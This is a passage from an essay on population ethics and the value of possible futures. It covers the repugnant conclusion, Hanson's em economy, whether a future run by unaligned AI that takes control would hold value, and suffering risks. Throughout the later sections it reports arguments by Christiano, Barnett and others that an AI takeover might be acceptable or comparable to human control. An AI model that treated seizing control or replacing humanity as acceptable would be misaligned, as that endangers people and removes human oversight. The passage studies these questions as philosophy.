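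### The repugnant conclusion

The preference for ten trillion ems is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Population ethicists have spent four decades looking for a view that avoids this conclusion without implying something worse.

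The average view avoids this but implies that adding someone with a welfare of 90 to a world where everyone else has 100 makes the world worse. It also implies that if everyone is in agony at −100, adding people in slightly milder agony at −90 makes the world better. Parfit objected that if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, we would have to study how well off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have children.

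The same problem affects the em world. About a hundred billion people have lived so far. If their average welfare was 5, immediate extinction would leave the average at 5, while ten trillion ems at 1 would lower it to about 1.04. The average view would rank extinction above a world of people who were glad to exist. If the average welfare of past people was −5, the view would rank the same em world above extinction.

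Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion in its original form because, on these views, adding lives barely worth living doesn't improve the world. However, they can imply that adding lives of suffering is better than adding a large enough number of mildly good lives. With a threshold of 2, adding ten trillion ems at welfare level 1 lowers the total value by 10^13, while adding ten billion people in agony at −100 lowers it by only about 10^12. Some philosophers replace the threshold with a range, and say that adding a life within it makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. Many pairs of futures are then incomparable, and the scale from 0 to 1 no longer applies.

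One could resist the conclusion more directly by arguing that creating ems does them no favour, since they would have missed nothing by never existing. If so, happy ems add nothing to the value of the future, and we should judge their world by what happens to people who will exist anyway. But most people think it is wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but torment, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the misery of possible people counts while their happiness does not.

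Parfit also showed why it is hard to simply insist that the smaller, happier world is better. His argument fits Hanson's scenario well because humans survive and prosper in it. We start with ten billion people at a welfare of 100 and add ten trillion ems at 1, without harming anyone. It is hard to see how this makes things worse. Average welfare is now about 1.1. If we then change the economy so that everyone, human or em, has a welfare of 1.5, total and average welfare both rise and inequality disappears, so this world seems better than the previous one.

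But if adding the ems didn't make the world worse, and the change to the economy made it better, then ten trillion lives at 1.5 are better than ten billion at 100. To reject this, we have to say that adding people with lives worth living was bad, or that an equal world with higher welfare was not an improvement, or deny that "better than" is transitive or that we can compare all these worlds. The expected-value calculation needs both transitivity and comparability.

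Other philosophers accept the conclusion and argue that it only seems repugnant. We may not intuitively grasp the difference between ten billion and ten trillion, and we may picture a life "barely worth living" as miserable, although it is by definition good on balance. Another view, discussed later, is that some goods are so much better than others that no number of lesser goods can match them. On any of these views, we still need to know how good em lives would be.

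### Are lives near subsistence worth living?

Hanson thinks that life on near-subsistence wages can be worth living, as the title of his blog post "Poor Folks Do Smile" suggests. In his book, he points out that almost all humans earned such wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still did when he wrote. Anyone who thinks these wages make life not worth living must think the same of most lives that have ever been lived. But we can be glad that those people existed and still want future people to have better lives, even if fewer people exist. Caplan adds that the parents of a child destined for poverty would take no comfort from hearing how common poverty is.

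The best evidence on the question comes from *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on 2,966 interviews with people at 19 sites in 18 countries, who lived mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64 per cent of households received any cash during the study, so the researchers estimated incomes from the market value of people's possessions. At most sites, the estimate was below $1,000 per person per year.

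Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The average across the sites was 6.8. Four sites averaged above 8, about as high as the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1. In the Gallup World Poll, no country with a GDP per head below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5. Part of this gap comes from the question, because Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder. Galbraith and colleagues report that people usually give answers 0.3 to 0.6 points higher when asked about satisfaction instead. They found a difference of a full point in the most recent comparison, but even that is too little to explain averages above 8.

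Richer people at these sites were somewhat more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the variation between individuals. Adding each person's village to the model raised the share explained to 35 per cent. Something about the villages mattered more than money, and the researchers suggest it could be social support, trust or contact with nature.

Other surveys are less encouraging. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral, though it warns that people in different cultures express happiness differently. According to Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), surveys show that people living in poverty do not romanticize it as some outsiders do. But *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier fieldwork in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high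 happiness.

None of these surveys asked people whether their lives were worth living, and we don't know which score corresponds to a welfare of zero. If it is 5, the average site is well above zero but the lowest is only just above. If it is 2, every site is comfortably above zero. On the total view, this zero point determines whether adding ten trillion people makes the future better or worse.

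The results are also hard to apply to ems. A village with little cash may still have plenty of food and free time, whereas ems would be near subsistence in everything and would work for most of their waking hours. They would have close friends and trusted colleagues, which may be part of why the villages are happy, but much less freedom than the villagers to do as they liked. On the other hand, they would escape hunger, disease and the deaths of young children, which make poverty terrible for many people today. Hanson argues that ems would also be spared the shame of low status, since nearly everyone around them would be equally poor. Galbraith and colleagues tested whether having richer neighbours makes people less satisfied, and could neither find such an effect nor rule it out.

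Caplan's more serious worry was coercion. If pain or the threat of deletion made ems work harder, their owners could use either freely, because an em might be unable to leave. Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, that low wages would leave little profit in owning ems, and that pain seems to motivate only simple physical work. He said nobody thinks torture would make today's most productive people more productive.

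Caplan replied on Econlib that this research covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. He thought threats would work even better on ems, because someone who owns a million copies of one worker knows what that worker can do. A slave owner without that knowledge may set quotas too high and punish people who could not have met them.

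A single weapons programme is weak evidence, and Caplan's two criticisms partly undermine each other. Employers who copied only docile people who loved to work would have little reason to frighten the copies. His argument does show that we can't infer the welfare of ems from their wages alone, because an em who can quit might earn the same as one who can't.

### Would competition stop at hard work?

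Even if Hanson is right about the first ems, competition could keep changing them. Bostrom described two ways in which this might remove what makes their lives valuable. In one, which he called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks, such as "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, games, art and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

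In the other scenario, uploads give up their minds piece by piece. An upload that rarely does its accounts can save money by deleting its knowledge of arithmetic and renting an arithmetic module when it needs one. It might then do the same with language, and finally with decisions about its own life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so they spread, and uploads that insist on doing everything themselves fall behind.

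The result could be an advanced economy of modules in which nobody feels anything. Bostrom compares its larger structures to companies, which are complex and capable but have no feelings apart from those of the people in them. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes *Superintelligence*, where he called such a society "A Disneyland with no children". He doesn't claim that it will happen. For example, if a mathematics module worked well only with the language module it grew up with, the most efficient combination might still be about the size of a human mind.

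Play and art might survive if they showed other people what someone could do, as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Much display in nature helps animals attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. Auditors might also be able to certify a mind's abilities by inspecting it directly, which could take less effort than having it write a poem. And some displays are worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

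Scott Alexander made a similar argument about Hanson's scenario. He suggested that employers could give ems stimulants and remove their interest in sex, until they wanted to think only about their work. He saw almost no interesting difference between that world and an economy of mindless machines, and wasn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people absorbed in their work can still have valuable lives. His example was Alexander himself, who had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and spent much of his spare time writing long essays. Hanson also thought that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one would miss. Love and sex can help people form and maintain relationships, which matter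 at work too. He expected competitive employers to try to repair and reuse these traits before discarding them.

The first part of this reply seems right. Someone who concentrates for 12 hours a day is still conscious, and may enjoy it. The second part is convincing only while ems have roughly human brains, since the benefit of breaks may depend on how those brains work. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that a company would switch to an em that did the same job with 10 per cent less processing power, so trimming minds would be very profitable. Hanson told another reader that we know of no separate "self-awareness" part to cut out of a brain. The reader answered that people able to emulate brains could run endless experiments on them and would surely learn more.

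Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. If his argument holds only for the early em era, it covers a year or two of a future that could last billions of years. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2017) does not fear a future of unconscious agents either, but calls Bostrom's paper the most serious statement of the concern.

Still, we would have to be fairly sure that competition will eliminate conscious minds before treating the em world as worthless. Suppose a lasting em civilisation would be worth 0.1 if its members stayed conscious and happy, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value would fall below the earlier threshold of 0.011 only if the chance of losing consciousness or happiness were above 89 per cent. If the good version were worth only 0.02, a chance above 45 per cent would be enough.

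Bostrom's "hobbyists", whom he also calls "eudaemonic agents", might survive as a minority if the law protected their property. Suppose they begin with half of all resources but spend a tenth of their income on things they enjoy, so their wealth doubles nine times while their rivals' wealth doubles ten times. If the rivals' wealth doubles every month, after ten months it has grown 1,024-fold and the eudaemonic agents' wealth has grown 512-fold. After a hundred months, if growth could continue that long, the eudaemonic agents would hold less than 0.1 per cent of all resources.

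The eudaemonic agents would end up far richer in absolute terms than they began. Bostrom still calls this outcome a disaster, because their rivals would have taken resources that could have supported many more worthwhile lives. If value is proportional to the resources used well, a future in which the eudaemonic agents kept 0.1 per cent of resources and used them perfectly would be worth 0.001. It would be worth more if new resources ran out sooner, while the agents' share was still large.

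Bostrom doubts that an unregulated market would protect minds that keep their mental functions instead of outsourcing them. Powerful rivals might steal their property or change the laws, and some of their descendants might stop caring about anything except growth. Even people who all wanted such minds to exist in a million years might each leave it to others to pay for them. He suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising these minds. A single country that did this would fall behind its competitors, so he concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could do it.

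A singleton would not have to ban mindless workers. Property-owning robots that felt nothing could even be useful if they enlarged the economy enough to leave eudaemonic agents with more resources in total. But the singleton's value would depend on who controlled it. Bostrom's examples of singletons range from a democratic world government to a world dictatorship, and his 2002 list of existential catastrophes included one upload imposing its preferences on everyone else.

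## Would a future shaped by unaligned AI contain anything we value?

An upload that imposed its preferences on everyone else would at least start with human preferences. A singleton could also form around an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what its makers or users want. Many people who fear this outcome value the resulting future at about zero because they picture the AI as a paperclip maximiser. Some unaligned AIs would produce a future worth that little, but it is less clear that the ones people are likely to build would.

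### How typical is the paperclip maximiser?

Yudkowsky has said that in the paperclip story he had in mind, nobody wants paperclips. Training rewards an AI for one thing, and as the AI becomes more capable, it settles on a goal that grew out of the reward in a way nobody foresaw. The arrangement of matter that best satisfies this goal happens to be a tiny molecule shaped a bit like a paperclip. In the popular version, the owners of a factory tell an AI to make paperclips, and it carries on until nothing else is left. More careful instructions might prevent that outcome, but they wouldn't help in Yudkowsky's version, because nobody chose the goal.

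Greater intelligence would not correct such a goal, as with Yudkowsky's mind that never gets bored. Humans are often both clever and kind, but they became kind because their ancestors lived in families and groups, and AI systems have no such history.

In 2025, a blogger who sorts "AI doom" fears into seven layers gave some reasons to doubt that the first very capable AIs will be paperclip maximisers. Neural networks trained separately, even on different kinds of data, tend to represent the world in similar ways. Their mistakes have also become less strange. Researchers used to fool image-recognition networks by adding noise that no human would notice. With networks trained using newer methods, changes to an image that make the network mistake one handwritten digit for another often make the image look like the other digit to people too.

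This evidence is about what AIs understand, and the blogger accepts that two AIs that understand the world in the same way can still want different things. An AI could know exactly what people mean by kindness and not care about it. Matthew Barnett, who has argued that unaligned AI may be no worse than human control, expects AIs' preferences to use human concepts because AIs learn largely from human writing, even where those preferences differ from what their makers wanted. That would make molecular paperclips less likely, but some human concepts would also make poor goals for a universe.

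In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people who expect to be happy for their AI descendants tend to compare them to children. He thought comparing them to companies would be just as accurate, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its profits. Although profit is an entirely human concept, it is far from obvious that this future would be worth having.

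### Unaligned but not worthless

Christiano mainly argued that we should ask separately whether an AI is aligned and whether its success would be good. If AI systems spread through the universe and got what they wanted, this could be good because they wanted what we want. It could also be good because they flourished in their own way and we were glad for them, as we might be for a distant civilisation that had never heard of us.

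Christiano also distinguished between whether an AI can suffer and whether it wants good things. It would be wrong to torture a cruel dictator, because he can feel pain, but that is no reason to give him control of a galaxy. Similarly, people might owe an AI decent treatment and still have good reason to keep it from power. Christiano worried that compassionate people would confuse the two questions, especially once companies could build AIs designed to win sympathy. He thought an AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than its experiences, because its preferences determine how it uses the resources of space.

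Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth A, a future controlled by a good successor must be worth more than 0.9A. This test is demanding, because an AI that would produce a future worth 0.5A fails it, even though that future is better than a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of extinction and a 40 per cent chance of aligned AI, which is worth 0.4A.

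When pressed for a number, Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25 per cent of the expected value lost by failing to build aligned ones. He said more thought could change this to zero or to over 90 per cent. If a future with aligned AI is worth 0.1, as K was in earlier examples, his guess makes R about 0.025 for a takeover by unaligned AI.

An average of 25 per cent could mean that every unaligned AI would produce a quarter of the value that an aligned AI would, or that one in four would be as good as an aligned AI and the other three would be worthless. In the second case, it matters a great deal which unaligned AI gets control. Christiano thought that if there were any good successors, there were probably many.

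One reader of the essay didn't mind a universe of paperclips. He would have preferred a human future, but he liked the idea of humanity leaving a permanent mark on the universe, and doubted he would find his distant descendants' values less ridiculous than making paperclips. Christiano answered that even if a universe of paperclips were halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding it would be nearly as important as before. More exactly, it would be half as important, which is still a lot.

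### Handing the future to strangers

Christiano's argument that good successors exist begins with the golden rule. He thinks the people of Earth should hesitate to harm the people of another star system, for much the same reasons one country should hesitate to harm another. If aligning AI is very hard, a considerate civilization might choose to hand the future to a decent but alien AI rather than risk extinction.

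He then described a procedure, which he called implausible and "completely insane", for finding such an AI. We would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own planet and receive another. All would be better off than if each had accepted a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

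The problem is that selfish civilisations would keep their own planet and take another as well. Christiano proposed testing the simulated people first and releasing them only if they would release others in the same way. If one civilisation in ten passed, we would have to run about ten simulations for each civilisation we released.

Even a selfish person might have a reason to take part, because we can't be sure that we aren't taking the test ourselves inside someone else's simulation. If we are, our generosity could get us out. A reader pointed out that the test would be difficult, because whether a civilisation passes depends on how it would treat the civilisation it simulates, and the same is true of that civilisation, and so on. We could simulate all this perfectly only for civilisations that use less computing power than ours. For the rest, we would have to predict what aliens do in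 situations we couldn't simulate.

Another reader asked whether such people would really be unaligned, since they presumably share many of our values if we would be happy to give them the universe. This is partly a dispute about the word "unaligned". By Christiano's definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its makers want. People who evolved in a simulation would be pursuing their own aims, so they could share many of our values and still be unaligned. The essay makes a good case that some unaligned minds would be good successors, but its best example is a civilisation of evolved, social creatures, and we can infer little from that about an AI trained to predict text or earn money.

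Christiano still thought we should strongly prefer aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that was probably good, because people who keep control can think for longer and hand it over later. He regarded a good successor as a plausible "Plan B".

### Would the AIs be conscious?

In 2024, Barnett argued that on the total view the value of alignment is very uncertain and perhaps close to neutral, because that view gives no special weight to human preferences. If the universe is full of beings who get what they want and enjoy it, the total is the same whether they want luxury watches or paperclips. Alignment would then matter to a total utilitarian only if it led to more conscious beings or better lives for them.

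Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. Several leading theories attribute consciousness to how information moves through a mind, and an AI could copy that process whatever its goals were.

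The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks consciousness is probably a fairly accidental product of human evolution. To show that something can achieve difficult goals without thinking, he imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions, then resets time and tries another series if the universe does not end up full of paperclips. An outside observer would see it defend its factories and outwit its enemies, as a brilliant engineer with a plan would.

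The example shows that competence alone isn't evidence of experience, although nobody can build this machine, and an AI that had to succeed at the first attempt would need to do a great deal of thinking. Soares also gives a reason not to infer too much from behaviour that resembles ours. Suppose that humans always said "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing, and that saying this was what mattered morally. Seeing a dog sneeze wouldn't tell us whether it did the same, because we can explain the sneeze without assuming that it did.

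One of Barnett's critics similarly questioned whether AIs would feel pleasure and pain, which help animals learn. When engineers train a neural network, a separate procedure measures its errors and adjusts its connections. The network never receives the measurement as an input, so it may not need anything like pain. The critic gave a very rough 20 per cent probability to the idea that brains need such feelings because, unlike AIs, they have to learn and act at the same time.

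The blogger with the seven layers gave an 80 per cent chance that AI successors would be conscious, and thought consciousness less likely the more those successors relied on searching through plans. Another reader of Barnett's work expected a misaligned AI to produce no experiences, neutral ones, or ones that were good or bad at random. Random experiences might cancel out, so to give an AI future a high value, we need some reason to expect that it will contain experiences and that they will be good on balance.

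### Who would try to create good lives?

Some humans want to create more good lives, but Barnett thinks this is a weak reason to expect more of them under human control than under AI control. Few people are total utilitarians. Far more animals exist because people want to eat them than because anyone wanted them to have good lives, and most people would rather preserve wild habitats than convert them into something that supports more welfare. If humans solve alignment, he expects them to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. The number of conscious AIs would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, which would be much the same whether humans or AIs were in control.

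A commenter who works on AI risk replied that almost all the value of the future will come from people who deliberately create it, not from the by-products of an economy. If humans deliberately used 1 per cent of resources in the best way, and the rest produced a thousandth as much value per unit, that 1 per cent would produce over 90 per cent of all value. An AI civilisation with the same economy but no altruists would then be worth less than a tenth as much as the human one.

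The commenter also expected the deliberate share to be larger than 1 per cent. People who live very long lives and get advice from much smarter minds may come to care more about doing good. Those who don't may spend their money competing for land on Earth or the most beautiful stars. Altruists who only wanted computing power could then buy most of it cheaply.

Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when someone creates it for themselves, so an AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much to the total as if it had given that experience to somebody else. This is true, but the total also depends on how many such experiences there are. Ten billion selfish people, or a few selfish AIs, could use almost none of the universe's computing power to create such experiences unless they also wanted to create others like themselves.

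Selfishness could affect humans as well as AIs. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks whether most people will aim at the good. If they won't, human control would be less valuable too. The comparison depends on whether an AI is as likely as a human to want to fill the universe with good lives.

Another critic of Barnett offered a model of this. In the model, there are a million possible values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, giving each equal weight. Total utilitarianism is one of the thousand, so it gets 1/1,000 of the weight. An unaligned AI also holds a thousand values, but they are drawn at random from the million. Total utilitarianism has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them and would then get 1/1,000 of the weight, so on average it gets one millionth. By total utilitarian standards, human control is therefore a thousand times better in this model.

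Barnett rejected the assumption that utilitarianism is one value among a million. He thinks that creating many good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of minds might hit upon, as many civilisations might think of building pyramids. The result depends heavily on how likely this is. If the chance that the AI's values include total utilitarianism is 50 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the average weight the AI gives it rises to 0.0005, half the weight humans give it. Barnett adds that AIs might be more utilitarian than people, since they could lack our attachment to wild nature and our reluctance to have very large populations.

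The critic replied that some humans are utilitarians because humans feel pleasure and pain and sympathise with others, and that an AI may do neither. AIs might also lack whatever makes some of us want more people to exist. Barnett pointed out that companies put strong pressure on AIs to behave kindly. The critic answered that if this pressure really produces kind AIs, alignment has largely succeeded. They seem to have been imagining different AIs. Barnett's were trained to be helpful but still had preferences of their own, while the critic's had values barely influenced by ours.

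The critic's position seems stronger on the total view. Some people are known to care about doing good by that standard, and knowing nothing about an AI's aims is no reason to expect it to do as much good as people would. But this supports a large difference in value between human and AI futures only if deliberately created lives are far better than others and humans who reflect do create them. Someone who doubts both should expect a much smaller difference.

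On many other moral views, alignment is clearly valuable whatever happens in distant galaxies. An unaligned AI might kill the eight billion people alive today, and Barnett agrees that this would be terrible. He thinks the case for delaying AI is weaker, because a delay would also deprive many of those people of the longer and richer lives that AI might give them.

### Sorting futures into bins

In 2022, Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger tried to make their expectations more precise by sorting futures into seven bins. The best is "strong utopia", which achieves at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value. Then come "weak utopia", "pretty good" outcomes, two kinds of "meh" outcome (with and without conscious experience), and finally weak and strong dystopias. Soares gave odds for each bin under several possible controllers of the future, but warned that the numbers were unstable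 guesses.

He expected misaligned AI to lead to a "valueless wasteland" by default. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange new minds, but he thinks it won't happen unless somebody aims for it.

His estimates for the other controllers are less extreme. He estimated that if humans somehow never built superintelligence, there would be a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20 per cent chance that humans would keep their part of the universe. Human control therefore doesn't guarantee a good future, and he thought that giving up superintelligence permanently would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using it well.

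Soares also asked what would happen if a randomly chosen alien species got whatever it would want after full reflection. He guessed that this would be much better than an empty universe, but orders of magnitude worse than a future run by humans of ordinary intelligence. He ranked it so far below the human future partly because he put the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at only one to two or one to three. He also allowed about a one in four chance that his whole way of thinking about this was badly mistaken.

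Someone more confident that aliens would be conscious would rate a future shaped by aliens one or two categories higher, but would change their rating of one shaped by misaligned AI less. Soares expects alien minds to resemble ours more than early AI minds do, because aliens, like humans, would have evolved.

A reader asked whether these results were true by definition, since "misaligned" already sounds bad. Another replied that the term covers any AI that takes permanent control and does something other than exactly what we wanted, whether the difference is small or huge. Under that definition, the outcome could fall in any bin, so the low score for misaligned AI depends on the claim that a small difference is unlikely or would be about as bad as a large one. The earlier argument about value fragility is an attempt to show that it would be about as bad.

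### Is the fear of AI a prejudice?

During the argument about utilitarian values, Barnett asked his critic whether the next generation of humans was just as worrying, since it will also have values that nobody alive can predict. Hanson goes further and accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, and he says their attitude deserves words like "hate" and "intolerance".

In Carlsmith's account of Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people and seize power, and more likely to want things that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is mere partiality towards our own kind.

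Some of this criticism is unfair to its targets. As Carlsmith points out, Yudkowsky and others who share his fears are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds, whatever those minds are made of. It isn't prejudice to fear someone whose difference is that he likes to murder people. People who oppose racism or cruelty to animals usually appeal to something that everyone involved shares, such as the ability to feel. Even a very tolerant ethics needs some basis for treating babies differently from apples.

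Hanson expects AIs to be like us because people will design them to fill roles that humans fill now, and because the law will restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws this conclusion too quickly, because an AI can do a human job without human values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

Carlsmith takes Hanson's other argument more seriously. Human values have changed enormously, and Hanson thinks this was due more to competition and chance than to moral reasoning. If the same forces continue, people in the distant future could be as alien to us as any machine. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much the ancient Greeks would dislike our world if they understood it. But even if Hanson is right and our descendants would create a future with no value by our standards, that gives anyone who cares about the future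 a reason to influence the values of future humans as well, not a reason to worry less about the values of AIs.

Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they didn't force their values on us. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Carlsmith thinks our own gladness is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created a civilisation that wanted as much suffering as possible, it too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Hanson can't easily use Carlsmith's test, because he denies that reasoning explains most of the change in values since the Greeks.

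Hanson's two arguments affect expected value differently. Suppose K is 0.1 and R is 0.01. If AIs will be like us, R might rise to 0.09. If future humans will be unlike us, K might fall to 0.02. Either change shrinks the gap from 0.09 to 0.01, so preventing an AI takeover becomes much less important. But both futures are fairly good in the first case and poor in the second, so the second leaves far more room for improvement.

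A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that AIs may not act as a group. Clever people could unite against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett similarly expects that no single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and that unaligned AIs will join society and campaign for legal rights. Humans might then keep some of the resources. If they kept a tenth of them, a future that would have been worth 0.1 under full human control would be worth at least 0.01, provided value is proportional to resources and the AIs do no harm with the rest.

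### Making a takeover less bad

If some unaligned AIs would produce better futures than others, people could try to improve the future that follows a takeover as well as trying to prevent one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that unaligned AI takes over permanently and that K is 0.1. Suppose also that half of the AIs that might take over would create futures worth 0.05 and the other half futures worth nothing. R is then 0.025, in line with Christiano's guess. The two kinds of work compare as follows:

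| Change | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|
| Cut the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9% | 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.025) = 0.00075 |
| Raise the share of better AIs from 50% to 70% | 0.1 × (0.035 − 0.025) = 0.001 |

If every unaligned AI would create a future worth 0.025, R would be the same, but the second kind of work would achieve nothing. The value of that work depends on how much unaligned AIs differ in the futures they would create, and on whether anyone can tell which AIs would create better ones.

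Christiano thought people had put very little effort into this question, even compared with alignment, and his best guess was that it is the most important question in moral philosophy. The commenter who stressed deliberate value accepted that shaping the preferences of AIs that might seize power could do a great deal of good, though less than keeping humans in control. A more radical proposal in the same discussion was that humanity willingly give most of its resources to a carefully designed successor, whose moral views people could agree on without knowing what position they would have in the new world. The commenter offered this as something Barnett's views would support, not as his own plan.

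One difficulty is that anyone who can give an AI good second-best values may already be able to align it. The plan would be useful only if rough influence over values is easier to achieve than precise control. That could be the case if, for instance, training on human culture tends to produce minds that care about each other even when they disobey their makers. The 2025 blogger used Yudkowsky's phrase "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun" as his minimum for a worthwhile successor. He gave an 80 per cent chance that successors would be conscious and a 90 per cent chance that there would be more than one of them. Multiplying these gives 72 per cent, which doesn't account for whether they would care about each other or have fun.

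The blogger also used the value of successors to argue against a 30-year pause in AI development. In his example, a pause carries a 15 per cent risk of a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers. Building AI carries a 10 per cent risk that a successor species kills everyone and creates a future 70 per cent as good as ours would have been. If success is worth 1 and a permanent collapse is worth almost nothing, pausing is worth 0.85 and building AI is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. He would build AI in this case, but would prefer the pause if the killer were a paperclip maximiser.

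Even then, however, his numbers favour building AI, with an expected value of 0.9 against 0.85 for pausing. The quality of the successor would change the answer only if the pause carried a risk of between 3 and 10 per cent. The example also assumes that AI would be perfectly safe after the pause, which favours pausing, and that AI would remove the risk of nuclear war, which favours building it now.

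Hoping for a good successor could also do harm. Christiano said the topic scared him a little because people seem to take it as permission to hope for the best without any real justification, and humanity would have no chance to correct the mistake. In the table's example, raising the share of better AIs to 70 per cent would no longer be worthwhile if the resulting complacency raised the chance of a takeover from 10 to about 11.5 per cent.

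## Could the value that remains be negative?

Hoping for a good successor is riskier if some successors would create futures worse than extinction. If only welfare matters, a future without minds can't be worse than extinction, because nobody in it suffers, but a future with minds and no concern for them can be. Researchers call the possibility of astronomical suffering a suffering risk, or s-risk. Rounding the value of an em world to zero ignores this risk as well as any small value the world might have.

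### A small chance of a terrible future

Suppose an em world has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −0.5, perhaps because some owners torture the minds they control. Its expected value is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.0095 − 0.025 = −0.0155

The most likely outcome is slightly good, but the expected value of the em world is negative, so even someone with no special aversion to risk would consider it worse than extinction. If extinction is worth 0, the good version 0.01 and the terrible version −0.5, the expected value is negative whenever the chance of the terrible version is above 0.01/0.51, or about 2 per cent. If the good version were worth 0.1, that chance would have to be above about 17 per cent.

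A negative R also changes which actions do the most good. Suppose every catastrophe would lead to this em world, P is 0.8 and K is 0.1. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.0155), or about 0.0012, slightly more than the 0.001 it would gain if R were zero. Halving the chance of the terrible version raises R from −0.0155 to −0.00275, which gains 0.2 × 0.01275, or about 0.0026. That is more than twice the gain from cutting the risk of catastrophe by one point.

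In *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (2024), the forum writer OscarD sketched three probability distributions for the value of the future. If very bad futures have a significant chance, we should try to make them less likely or less bad, whatever the risk of extinction. If they are very unlikely and good futures differ enormously in value, turning moderately good futures into superb ones may matter most. If both extremes are nearly impossible, preventing extinction looks best. OscarD knew of no strong arguments for any of these distributions and thought people relied heavily on intuition, and the 5 per cent in the example above has no stronger basis.

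### The plain, the peak and the pit

In an online discussion of suffering risks, one participant pictured the futures that superintelligent AI might create as a landscape in which height represents value. Most of it is a flat plain of worthless futures, where paperclip maximisers and similar machines simply kill everyone. A tall, narrow peak represents futures created by AI that shares our values. Around the peak is a pit much deeper than the peak is high, containing many futures created by AIs with almost the right values. Such an AI might keep people alive and conscious but misunderstand what makes their lives good.

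The participant would prefer the plain if the pit is more likely than the peak. A deep enough pit would justify this preference even if it were less likely than the peak. For example, if the peak is worth 0.1, the plain 0 and the pit −0.5, aiming for the peak is worse than settling for the plain whenever the pit is more than a fifth as likely as the peak.

One reason to expect negative value is that a very good future needs many things to go right, while a single failure can make a future terrible. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compared a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure with one containing only intense physical pain. The world of pleasure may be good but is surely not very good, while the world of pain is much worse than nothing. Similarly, a universe full of suffering insects seems very bad to many people who would see little value in a universe full of happy ones.

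This asymmetry depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, bliss could be as simple as pain. Another participant objected that even on an objective list view, the extra ingredients of a good life may be complicated without using much more matter or energy. The best futures could then be about as good as the worst are bad. As the car factory example showed, having more ways to fail also does not make failure more likely when people are trying to avoid it. An AI that knew what suffering was and avoided causing it might also avoid futures with negative value without understanding all of human values.

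Futures that seem to have almost no value may in fact have negative value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a misaligned AI might create many digital minds because they were useful to it, and would probably not care about their welfare. A future controlled by a paperclip maximiser would have negative value if its workers could suffer.

### Would future agents seek what we want to avoid?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think that space settlement by humanity's descendants has positive expected value on most views that judge a future by its welfare. Their main argument compares what future agents will want for others with what we would want after careful reflection. These preferences could be "parallel", meaning future agents want what we would want, "orthogonal", meaning they care about things that are neutral to us, or "anti-parallel", meaning they value exactly what we disvalue.

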